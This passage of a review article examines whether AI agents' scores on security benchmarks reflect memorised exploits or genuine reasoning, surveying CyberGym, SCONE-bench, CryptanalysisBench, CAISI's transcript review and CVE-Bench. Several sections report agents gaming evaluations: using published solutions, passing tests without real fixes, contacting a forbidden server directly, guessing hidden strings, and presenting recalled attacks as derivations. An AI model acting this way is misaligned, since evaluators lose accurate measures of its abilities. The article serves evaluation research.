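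Each puzzle can have no insertion, one of the four single insertions or the combined one, with or without renaming and with or without obfuscation. That gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original. The tool runs a known solution to check that each version is still solvable. This check is important because many publicly shared rewriting rules accidentally change what the code does, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods.

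Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models, all from the second half of 2025 or shortly before, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. They also ran four of the nine with a high reasoning setting, for 13 configurations in all. Every configuration attempted every version five times, with a command line, Python and a budget of 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Each percentage below covers 1,040 runs:

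| Inserted code | No other change | Renamed | Obfuscated | Renamed and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| All four | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 24.2% |

Renaming alone lowered the score by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The separate drops from the four single insertions add up to 17.1 points, but combining the insertions lowered the score by 34.0 points, even though the combination used less of each. The high reasoning setting made little difference.

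Renaming lowered performance more when the code was also cluttered: by 7.3 points with redundant loops and by 8.3 with all four insertions. This may be because familiar names help an agent find the original code among the additions.

The obfuscation scores are inflated because agents could run the three simplest programs without reading them. Agents solved nearly every version of those three. Assuming they solved all of them, they scored only about 12 per cent on the other 13 puzzles with obfuscation alone.

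### What robustness counts against

An agent that needed to see the exact text it had memorised should have done worse after renaming, so the results are good evidence that these agents didn't need it. The agents may still have recalled some of the original programs, because the puzzles were easy enough that an agent could solve the original version from memory and the others by reading the code.

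A short puzzle contains nearly everything an agent needs to solve it, so renaming may matter more for larger targets, such as the real software in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

An agent that succeeds on a rewritten task may still be using a memorised exploit template tied to the program's structure. Evolve-CTF deliberately keeps the exploit strategy fixed, so an agent that recognises a standard encryption scheme can apply the usual attack even if the variables are renamed. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents recreate existing software, has a similar limitation. On its Ubuntu tasks, the median overlap between an agent's code and the original was 0.014 per cent of lines, but exact matching can't detect memorised code that an agent has renamed or rearranged.

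An agent could also have memorised the answer itself. Evolve-CTF rewrites the code but keeps the task description and, presumably, the hidden string that the agent has to find. An agent that remembered this string from a public walkthrough could have submitted it without reading any code. Obfuscating the code wouldn't have prevented this, so the very low scores on obfuscated puzzles suggest that agents rarely did it.

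### Why a lower score is hard to interpret

Rewriting a program may make it hard to read as well as unfamiliar. Honarvar and colleagues link the lower scores to the more sophisticated tool use that the rewritten puzzles required. Agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original puzzles and 8,776 on those with combined insertion. Much of the increase came from agents searching the code for keywords and then reading the surrounding lines.

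Obfuscation didn't cause a marked rise in tool calls, but the transcripts suggest that it still caused practical difficulties. Honarvar and colleagues compared two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at the same obfuscated puzzle. In both, the model quickly recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a program to decompress it. One program worked, and the model then solved the puzzle fairly easily. The other contained a syntax error, and the model used up most of its budget before correcting it. Being unable to recall a memorised puzzle wouldn't explain that failure.

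Across the whole experiment, 97.9 per cent of failures came from reaching the token limit and only 1.1 per cent from submitting three wrong answers. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that rewriting mostly made agents work harder and seldom led them to wrong conclusions. That is plausible, but an agent that could no longer use its template and was searching without success would also run out of tokens.

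More time can turn such failures into successes without any new insight. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break cryptographic schemes. When Claude Mythos 5 had sixteen hours per task instead of two, 57 failures on the benchmark's harder tier became successes, while 12 successes became failures. In about 49 of the 57, the model had already located the weakness in the shorter run.

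Rewriting can also remove hints that have nothing to do with memory. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) points out that test contracts often have suggestive names for variables, functions or the contract itself. A model that had never seen the contract could still do worse after renaming.

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that obfuscation made models miss some flaws but detect others they had previously missed. Coding agents showed both effects too. Losing useful memories can't explain the improvements, so obfuscation must also affect models in other ways.

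### Keeping the form and changing a rule

The converse test keeps a task's familiar form but changes a rule so that the remembered answer is wrong. It can expose memorised templates that a perturbation test misses. In the refund example, the form and offices would look the same, but both offices would now read 03/04 as 4 March. A customer who still tried to claim a late refund from London would be repeating the remembered answer.

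In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for language models in general. They describe a task as a function *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*), which gives the correct answer to the input *x* under background conditions *w*. Ordinary tests change *x*, whereas a counterfactual task keeps *f* and *x* but replaces the usual *w* with a less common one.

For example, 15 + 16 is 31 in ordinary arithmetic but 32 in base nine, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. A model that understands addition should be able to carry at nine instead of ten, whereas one that recites memorised sums will answer 31. That answer is more informative than knowing only that the model failed.

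Wu and colleagues used 11 such tasks. In one, models used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. In another, they judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. GPT-4 and three other models usually did better than chance on the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones.

A gap like this has other possible causes, and Wu and colleagues tried to control for two of them:

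- The model may not have understood the new rule. They therefore asked a simpler question as a check, such as which number comes next in base nine. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the main tasks.
- The changed task may be harder. They tried to match the difficulty, but concede that this isn't always possible. A musician asked for a note from a famous tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which takes an extra step.

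Models also scored higher on more common rules. They added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten. This looks like an effect of familiarity, so a changed rule isn't necessarily new to the model.

A model can sometimes avoid the new rule by turning the task back into the familiar version and solving that. If the designer replaces "dogs" with "headphones" throughout a logic problem, the model can swap the words back. Changing the number base is harder to undo because it alters how the calculation works.

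Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Models that did well on the ordinary tasks also tended to do well on the changed ones, so some of their skill carried over.

Later studies found similar errors in newer models. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, changing the correct answer each time, and found that models often gave the stock solution anyway. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) changed 279 difficult mathematics problems, in some cases so that the original method no longer worked. Every model did worse on these, and many errors came from applying a remembered technique without checking that it still fitted. Misapplying an exploit template is the same kind of error. Showing a model the original problem and its solution could make this error more likely.

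A model can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), stronger models coped well when only the wording of school mathematics problems changed, but even the strongest often tried to answer questions with an impossible premise.

### Changed rules in security tests

*PatchBench* (2026) tests whether agents can repair known flaws. It moves each flaw into a newer version of the same software, then changes the code so that the developers' original repair no longer works. An agent that remembers the old repair can't simply copy it, though it may still remember the general idea.

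*Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models on flawed programs and their repaired versions. Fewer than 30 per cent of responses contained correct reasoning about both versions. A model that recites a memorised flaw and one that can't follow the repair should both report the old flaw in the repaired code, so this result doesn't show how much of the failure was due to memorisation.

Agents don't always invent a flaw when there is none. In *Patch2Vuln* (2026), an agent compared old and new versions of software packages to work out which flaw an update had fixed. Five of the updates fixed no security flaw, and the agent reported none in all five. Two of these were easy because the programs hadn't changed.

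No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have involved changing a rule of a security protocol and then having an agent attack the result. The closest is *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents could turn a written description of a protocol into a formal model. The Tamarin program then uses the model to try to prove that the protocol is secure against an attacker who controls the network.

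Xiao and colleagues took ten protocols and made 139 altered descriptions. Of these, 101 changed how the parties exchange messages but kept the protocol secure, and 38 introduced a flaw. They compared their own system, MASTA, in which three agents divide the work, with three general coding agents:

| System and model | Secure changes included in the formal model | Introduced flaws detected |
|---|---|---|
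| MASTA, Qwen 3.5-plus | 74.5% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 96.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 75.3% |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.5-plus | 66.8% | 86.6% |

An agent that wrote down the well-known version of a protocol from memory would normally miss a flaw that Xiao and colleagues introduced, so the high detection rates are some evidence that the agents read the altered rules.

However, these results are weaker evidence than they look, because an agent gets credit if Tamarin finds that a relevant security property fails, even if a mistake in the agent's model caused the failure. On one protocol, MASTA detected every introduced flaw but scored zero for matching the expert model's results on the unaltered version. If its model wrongly made the secure protocol look broken, the same mistake could explain its detections on the altered versions.

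It is also hard to tell why agents left out secure changes. They may have fallen back on a remembered version, misread the description or made a mistake in Tamarin's language. *RFCLLM* (2026), a test of how well models understand network protocols, warns that security researchers often assume models read specifications perfectly. Xiao and colleagues add that public Tamarin models of some of the protocols may have been in the training data, but they didn't measure the effect.

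The agents in this test also didn't have to think of an attack, because Tamarin searched for one. They needed to understand the altered rules well enough to write them down, which is only the first part of protocol inference.

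## Testing on flaws and designs that models had not seen

Rewriting a published task changes how its flaw looks, but the model's training data may still have included a description of the flaw. Test designers can avoid this by choosing flaws that became public after the model's training cutoff.

An agent that succeeds mainly because it has read about particular flaws should do worse on flaws from after its training cutoff than on earlier ones. But a fair comparison needs earlier and later tasks that are otherwise alike, and real flaws also differ in other ways.

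### CyberGym before and after the cutoff

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest comparison of this kind. Its benchmark has 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects, all published between January 2017 and April 2025. In the main task, the agent gets the source code and a short description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The verifier accepts the input only if it crashes the program before the official fix but not after. The agent doesn't have to turn the crash into a full exploit.

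The researchers split the flaws at each model's cutoff, and tested the four models for which more than 50 flaws fell on the later side:

| Model | Flaws from before the cutoff | Flaws from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
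| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later flaws, and a difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

These results make it unlikely that nearly all of the agents' successes came from having read about the particular flaws. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because the later groups contain so few successes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would have had to fall by about 7 points, or more than half, for the drop to be statistically significant on a standard test. If memory of particular flaws had accounted for a quarter of its earlier successes, this comparison would probably not have detected it.

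An agent that solves few tasks may have solved those few from memory, so low success rates don't count against contamination, although Wang, Shi and colleagues also argue that they do. GPT-4.1's results without descriptions are more useful. It triggered the intended flaw in 3.5 per cent of all tasks and in 5 of the 142 later ones, also 3.5 per cent, though a rate based on five successes is very imprecise. All four models were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may both remember more and reason better.

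### SCONE-bench and repeated attempts

Smart contracts suit tests by date because each theft leaves a dated public record. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench in a project run by Anthropic and the research training programme MATS. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, all drawn from DefiHackLabs, a public collection that includes working exploit code. Models may well have seen the code for the older incidents in training.

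The agent works on a copy of the blockchain and has an hour to make a profit by attacking the contract. Ten models each had eight attempts at every contract. Between them, the ten models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51.1 per cent.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 on contracts robbed after 1 June 2025 and the other models on contracts robbed after 1 March 2025. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts, or 55.8 per cent, which implies a total of 34. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts it was tested on.

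If the total of 207 includes the same 19 and no other later contracts, the success rate on the earlier contracts was 188 of 371, or 50.7 per cent, so there is no sign of a drop on the later contracts. However, the later sample is small, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval for the success rate of about 39 to 71 per cent, and each percentage pools results from a different set of models.

Counting the best of eight attempts also makes a drop in the success rate of individual runs hard to see. An agent that succeeds in 50 per cent of its runs on a contract has a 99.6 per cent chance of at least one success in eight. If losing its memory of the incident cut its success rate to 25 per cent, that chance would still be 90 per cent.

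Xiao, Killian and colleagues prefer to measure the money an agent could have stolen, which came to $4.6 million for the later contracts. That measure makes sense for estimating harm, but it is a poor guide to how wide a range of unfamiliar contracts agents can attack, because two flaws accounted for 92 per cent of the total value.

### Later tasks can be easier or harder

The re-evaluation of EVMbench shows that comparing results by date can be misleading. Peng and colleagues point out that about 36 of EVMbench's 40 code repositories predate August 2025, so models released in late 2025 and 2026 may have trained on the published audit reports. In March 2026 they compared agents' results on EVMbench with results on 22 real thefts that took place after mid-February 2026. All the thefts happened after every tested model's release, which is a safer test than relying on a stated training cutoff.

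Most agents were better at detecting flaws in the new incidents than in EVMbench. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.5 per cent of the flaws in EVMbench and 65.0 per cent of those in the incidents (13 of the 20 for which it was graded). GLM-5 rose from 20.8 to 42.9 per cent. Of the eight combinations of model and settings tested on both sets, only Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools did worse on the incidents, falling from 37.5 to 30.0 per cent.

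The results were the opposite when agents had to exploit the flaws. The best agent scored 61.1 per cent on EVMbench's exploit tasks, but when five agents each attempted all 22 new incidents, all 110 runs failed.

The new tasks differed from EVMbench's in more than their dates, so it isn't safe to conclude from the detection scores that contamination didn't matter, or from the exploit scores that it explained everything. Each new incident involved one flaw serious enough that an attacker had used it, whereas EVMbench's repositories often contain several that may never have been exploited. The new exploit tasks also had a harder set-up, because agents had to work with the state of a real blockchain, obtain the funds they needed and finish with a net profit. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorisation.

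SCONE-bench gives a further reason to doubt that newness explains the re-evaluation's result of zero. Its agents ran on models no newer than those in the re-evaluation and also attacked copies of real blockchains, yet they exploited more than half of the contracts from after their cutoffs. But they had eight attempts, a large starting balance and a tool for finding profitable trades. These advantages, or differences between the incidents, are more likely than the date to explain the gap.

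A difference in difficulty between old and new tasks can also hide an effect of memory. Suppose memory adds 15 points to an agent's score on the old tasks, and the new tasks are easier, which also adds 15 points. The agent gets the same score on both sets, and a tester who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that memory had contributed nothing.

### Uncertain cutoffs and hidden contamination

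Outsiders usually have to take a developer's word for a training cutoff. For *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster at a 2026 security conference, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama relied on stated cutoffs when they collected 28 hacking challenges from 11 competitions held between September 2025 and March 2026. One of the two models they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026, after most of that period had passed. If its developer added material newer than the stated cutoff late in training, that material could have included some of the challenges.

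Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 11 of the 28 challenges, and Codex with GPT-5.3 solved 16. The poster doesn't compare these scores with scores on older challenges, so they can't show whether newness made the tasks harder. They do show that the agents could do a good deal, probably without having read the solutions. Claude Code identified the flaw in 27 challenges and Codex in 26. Both often failed to build the exploit, but doubling the time limit raised the number solved to 16 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex.

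To guard against run-time leakage, the researchers also discarded any run in which an agent opened a published write-up.

Testers can also use statistical methods to look for signs of contamination in the model itself, typically by comparing its responses to test questions with its responses to similar questions that weren't in its training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten such methods on models they deliberately contaminated with mathematics and science questions. Some methods detected the contamination fairly well at first but did much worse on the finished reasoning models, even though the models' scores were still inflated. In a second experiment, most methods did little better than guessing.

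Finding no contamination with one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a test. The experiments didn't involve security agents, so they can't show how often contamination affects security benchmarks or how often it goes undetected in them.

Wang, Li and colleagues also found that contaminated models became more confident on unseen questions that resembled the ones in their training data. Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, but this suggests that training on old test questions can affect a model's behaviour on new ones of the same type. If the same happens with security tasks, an agent trained on past challenges could have an advantage on later ones, and testing it only on challenges published after its training cutoff would not remove that advantage.

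### New flaws of familiar kinds

Even a reliable cutoff doesn't stop an agent from applying a familiar pattern to a new flaw. In the re-evaluation of EVMbench, all or nearly all of the agents detected the flaw in six of the 22 new incidents. These flaws followed well-known patterns, such as a clear arithmetic error within a single function. No agent detected the flaw in four other incidents, and only one agent did in each of five others. These harder flaws typically involved interactions between several contracts, or assumptions about trust that were specific to one protocol. We would expect this result if agents mostly matched new code to familiar patterns, but also if interactions are simply harder to reason about, as they are for people.

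Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two unreported flaws, from which they could have made $3,694 in total. GPT-5's run cost $3,476. The researchers say that success here indicates a genuine ability to exploit new contracts, and they rightly note that no account of these flaws existed for the agents to recall.

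But both flaws were ordinary oversights. In one contract, a function that should only have read the records could also change them. The other contract lacked a check on who could collect certain fees. Models have probably read about many similar mistakes, so they may have found these by applying a pattern learned for that class of flaw. The results also don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the 2,849 contracts could be exploited.

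A verifier that detects only known types of error can make it almost certain that any new flaw it confirms belongs to an old class. In another experiment, Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search current versions of 431 open-source projects and confirmed 25 unreported flaws. The verifier relied on tools that detect certain established types of error, mostly in how a program uses memory. An agent that devised an entirely new kind of attack would have received no credit unless the attack also triggered one of those tools.

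New flaws can also be too hard for agents to handle. *ZeroDayBench* (Lau, Sloot and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find and repair 22 new critical flaws in open-source software. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 couldn't yet do so autonomously. Without a matching set of published flaws, we can't tell whether the models failed because they had memorised nothing useful or would have failed on similar old flaws too.

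### Designs with no published attack

Some researchers test agents on whole designs that nobody is known to have broken. In 2024, CryptoFormalEval did this on a small scale with flawed protocols written for the purpose. Later studies have used real designs, whose weaknesses are unintended.

CryptanalysisBench, published in July 2026, has 191 tasks, each based on a cryptographic scheme. Most of the schemes were candidates in four competitions to choose US standards. Designers combine such schemes into secure protocols, for example using one to encrypt a message and another to sign it. (Cryptographers call the schemes "primitives", a third meaning of that word.) The agent gets the source code and has to break a stated security guarantee, perhaps by recovering a secret key or forging a message. The verifier then reruns the agent's program with new secrets.

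Fluri and colleagues know of practical published attacks on 49 of the schemes. Five models broke between 65 and 86 per cent of these. For the other 142, the researchers found no published attack that was fast enough to use in the test, and for nearly all of them no practical attack at all. The models broke 14 of these at full strength:

- Two had a flaw in the design itself.
- Two had a gap in the specification.
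- Ten had a bug in the program that the designers supplied with the scheme.

The ten bugs are weak evidence of protocol inference, since an agent can find a programming mistake without understanding why the scheme should be secure. The gaps in the specifications of two schemes, LIMA and DAGS, are more relevant because a programmer could follow either specification faithfully and still write insecure code, much as each office in the refund example follows its own rules correctly. All five models exploited the gap in LIMA.

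One of the two design flaws was in SpoC, a scheme for encrypting messages and protecting them from tampering. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 separately found the same way to recover its secret key. Fluri and colleagues believe nobody had reported this method before, and argue that the models' agreement is evidence of a real property of the design rather than a lucky run. The agreement is less useful for judging where the idea came from, because both models are Anthropic's and may share much of their training data.

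The other was in KINDI, a scheme for sharing secret keys. Its designers had left out a standard safeguard because they had a proof that the scheme was secure without it. Mythos 5 found an attack that showed the proof was wrong. Fluri and colleagues call the omission a familiar pitfall, so the model may well have known to look for it. But no one had published an attack on KINDI that used it, and the model had to work out the details from KINDI's code.

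### Recall and derivation in CryptanalysisBench

To examine recall, Fluri and colleagues read the transcripts of successful runs on the 49 schemes with published attacks. The Claude models often named a known attack early on, whereas GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rarely did. Models that named an attack didn't always use it. On FEAL-4, a famous old cipher, Sonnet 5 recalled the textbook attack and then solved the task another way.

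Some agents seem to have held back what they remembered. On one task, Mythos 5 noted that known attacks existed and added, "But I must work from first principles". The researchers had forbidden agents to search for attacks on the target, and they suspect this instruction may have led some agents to present remembered attacks as their own derivations. They conclude that they can't fully separate remembered attacks from derived ones using the transcripts.

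They also gave three models the published attacks on these schemes, usually as a research paper. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 36 to 45 of the 49, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. Opus 4.8's large gain suggests that it either hadn't memorised some of the attacks or couldn't recall them when needed.

The papers mostly helped by directing agents to an easier target, and seldom by supplying mathematics they lacked. One paper made an agent do worse, because the agent followed the demanding published attack and missed an easier one that it had found without help. In nearly half of the successful runs, the agent never opened the paper, so some of the improvement may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

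The best control for recall is AIMer, a signature scheme for which researchers published an efficient attack in May 2026. All the tested models had stated cutoffs of January 2026 or earlier. Fluri and colleagues asked six models to recover AIMer's secret under five limits on how much data they could collect. The models succeeded in 6 of the 30 combinations of model and limit, and never under the two strictest limits.

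Every success used a more elementary method than the paper's main one. No model reproduced the main method, even where it would have been the most efficient option. This supports the assumption that the models hadn't seen the paper. It also shows that an agent can break a scheme without reading the new attack on it, if a standard technique is good enough. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 added a shortcut that isn't in the paper and that let them succeed with much less data. The shortcut is some evidence of inference, because the models had to adapt the standard technique to this problem.

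Memorised knowledge could also hinder a model. In one failed run, Opus 4.7 recalled how much work textbook attacks required and abandoned the approach that worked for Opus 4.8.

These results are a poor basis for ranking the models. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 failed when they could collect the most data but succeeded under two tighter limits. An agent can always ignore data it doesn't need, so chance or a poor choice of software must have decided some of the runs.

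### LAPRAD and human guidance

People can supply part of the idea for an attack even when no one has published that attack before. In *LAPRAD*, Aygun, Afek and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o1 model to look for attacks on DNS, the internet's system for website names. They gave the model a known attack as an example and asked for others. A researcher then chose one of its suggestions, asked the model to develop it, and repeated this until the idea seemed worth testing.

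The process produced three new variants of an attack called CacheFlush, which slows down DNS servers by filling their memory with useless records. The variants got around developers' fixes for the original attack and worked against the latest versions of three widely used DNS programs. They are closer to attacks on a protocol than most of the other results, because they exploited features of the DNS rules rather than a mistake in one program.

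The researchers also used the process to rediscover two published attacks, KeyTrap and CacheFlush. Papers on both appeared after the model's stated cutoff of October 2023, so the model probably hadn't read them. But the people choosing among its suggestions had read them, and two of those people, Yehuda Afek and Anat Bremler-Barr, had helped discover CacheFlush.

A person who knows the answer can contribute a lot just by choosing which of the model's ideas to pursue. In the conversation that led to KeyTrap, the model offered five ideas in reply to one question, eight in reply to another and five in reply to a third. If the researcher picked one each time, there were 5 × 8 × 5 = 200 possible routes, and knowledge of the published attack could have helped them choose the right one. The follow-up questions could have contained further hints. Aygun and colleagues describe the choice of answers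 as the only source of bias, but that bias may be large.

Nobody knew the answer in advance for the new variants, so the researchers couldn't have steered the model towards it in the same way. But they were experts, they judged which ideas were promising, and they had started from an example of the same general attack. The variants are therefore better evidence that a model can help people adapt an example than that it can infer an attack on its own.

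The model was also unreliable at reporting where its ideas came from. When asked for the source of one idea, it cited the right standards documents but fabricated the quotations.

### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an improved attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its earlier level of security. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

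The model can't have copied a finished attack, because no attack this strong was public. The attack is also unlikely to have been an obvious use of existing knowledge, since specialists with access to the same literature and good reason to look for weaknesses had missed it.

Even so, the model could draw on techniques that cryptographers had developed for other schemes. The result therefore rules out a copied solution, but the model may have combined known methods in a new way, as human cryptographers often do when they make discoveries. The role of earlier work is clearer in the second result Anthropic announced, an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* (2026), the model sped up an existing line of attack.

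The researcher's contribution also matters. Willison (2026) quotes some of the messages that Anthropic published, at least some of which concern AES. In these messages, the researcher urged the model to keep trying when it treated the problem as impossible and refused to let it change targets, but offered no mathematical ideas. Without that pressure, an agent able to find the attack might still have given up.

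A single discovery also doesn't show how often a model would succeed on other unbroken designs. CryptanalysisBench gives a rough idea, though its models had far less time and no human guidance. With two hours per task, Mythos 5 found design flaws in two of more than a hundred schemes that had no practical published attack. Many of the others may have no flaw to find, so this isn't necessarily a low success rate.

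## Checking how a recorded success came about

After a run, testers can search its transcript for signs of how the agent succeeded. The transcript can show that the agent looked up an answer during the test, but it doesn't directly record what the model remembered from training.

Reading transcripts is slow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed almost 6,400 from recent tests and says each contains the equivalent of dozens of pages. Testers therefore often have language models do the first reading.

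### CAISI's search of its own logs

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the US centre searched its old test logs for cheating. Three language models each received a transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. For each suspected case, the models gave a confidence from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case in which cheating had apparently worked.

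The search covered Cybench, CVE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks agents to repair real faults in open-source software. NIST published these results:

| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Used a solution published on the web | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a later version of the code, which contained the repair | o3: 2 |
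| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Satisfied the tests without properly repairing the fault | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | Several, by at least five models |

The counts are low, but the reviewing models may have missed some cases. The counts also don't support a ranking of the tested models, because CAISI collected the logs for other purposes and didn't give every model the same number of attempts.

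Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. In one part of the Cybench search, all 14 models tried at least once to guess a puzzle's hidden string from clues in the task, and no guess was right.

Leakage can have a much larger effect when the agent needs access to a system that also contains the answer. In Park and Gleason's smart-contract experiment, isolation cut the agent's successes from 10 to 2.

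Some of the agents CAISI caught may not have broken any rule they were given. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI acknowledges that the Cybench instructions didn't forbid agents to look up solutions, and that the CVE-Bench instructions didn't require them to use the specified flaw. Another CVE-Bench rule was so broad that it seemed to forbid downloading the target's source code, which human researchers often do. CAISI has since clarified its rules, which also reduced false alarms from the reviewing models. It now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in security tests to installing software and visiting approved sites.

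The reviewing models became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Having the solution helps them notice shortcuts but makes them poorly suited to detecting recall. While developing the tool, CAISI sometimes deliberately made the reviewers oversensitive, for example by asking them to flag every success that differed from the expected solution. Such a reviewer would flag an agent that had worked out its own attack and approve one that had recited the published walkthrough from memory.

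Other transcript searches help to explain failures. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes three example scanners, which find refusals, signs that the agent suspected it was in a test, and commands that failed because a program wasn't installed. Checking for refusals and missing programs could keep a tester from mistaking either for a lack of understanding.

### A weak agent that passed a hard task

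Sometimes a score is suspicious in itself. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe an agent based on GPT-4o, a model they considered relatively weak at reasoning. It consistently passed a fairly complex task in which it had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. When they inspected its runs, they found that the agent had contacted the server directly. The verifier had checked that the server received a request, but not where the request came from.

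Zhu and colleagues corrected the verifier, a change that affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10 per cent. They also tightened the checks on nine tasks that involved attacking a database. The original check looked for a certain command in the database's records, but agents could get the command recorded without it taking effect. When agents had to extract particular data instead, success rates fell by up to 32.5 per cent.

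These drops must be relative to the earlier scores or apply only to the affected tasks, because they are too large to be percentage points on the whole benchmark. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, so failing three more would lower a score by at most 7.5 points, and failing nine more by at most 22.5. On either reading, the errors were large enough to matter to anyone interested in those kinds of attack.

The GPT-4o result stood out because the model was weak. If a strong model had used the same shortcut, its success would have seemed normal. An unexpected success also has more than one possible explanation, because a weak model could pass a difficult task by remembering a published exploit. Zhu and colleagues could identify the shortcut because the agent sent the server a request that they could trace.

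The revised benchmark also generates its secrets when the test starts, as a precaution against contamination. The original had fixed secrets written into its code, which a new model might have seen in training.

### VEX-Bench and unpublished answers

A designer can also try to leave no answer for an agent to find. VEX-Bench, published in September 2026, has 75 tasks about known flaws in third-party software components. The agent gets a project that uses such a component and has to decide whether the flaw affects the project, and if not, why not. The agent doesn't build an exploit, so its score is only indirect evidence of whether it could attack the project.

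Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-BENCH*, ran the agents in isolated containers that held neither the answers nor any scoring files. They removed each project's version history, which might have revealed a later fix. Agents could search the web for information about the flaws, but the answers weren't online, because five annotators with security experience had worked them out for the benchmark. This protection may not last, since the researchers have released the data and later models could train on it.

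Shi and colleagues also checked whether the public discussions they used to build the tasks revealed the answers. Only three of the 75 discussions addressed whether the flaw was exploitable, and none contained the benchmark's answer. They then asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to continue 19 of these discussions from their opening text. Of the 38 responses, 31 didn't match the original and six were refusals or blank. The remaining one matched only because the original repeated a title the model had already been given.

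This is good evidence that the two models hadn't memorised those discussions word for word, but much weaker evidence about what they knew of the flaws themselves. A model might know that a flaw matters only in an unusual configuration without being able to reproduce any text that says so.

Asking for a reason gives some further information about how an agent reached its answer. In 53 of the 75 cases, the right verdict is that the flaw doesn't affect the project, so an agent that always gave this verdict would score 70.7 per cent. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict in 89.3 per cent of cases, and both the right verdict and the right reason in 78.2 per cent. All nine models scored lower when the reason counted. However, a case can have more than one valid reason. Shi and colleagues looked at five of GPT-5.5's errors of one type and found that the evidence also supported the model's answer in four.

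Test designers can't keep the answers to an exploit test private in the same way if the test uses published flaws, because the published descriptions already contain much of the answer.

### ExploitGym's reviewing agent

ExploitGym (May 2026) checks how an agent succeeded as part of the scoring. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent gets an input that triggers a known flaw and has to turn it into an exploit. It must then submit a secret that it should be able to read only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have.

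A second agent then reviews every run in which the first agent captured the secret. It reads the transcript, the task materials and the files the first agent made. It is supposed to reject the run if the agent used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. Wang and colleagues, who built ExploitGym, report these results:

| Model | Secrets captured | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
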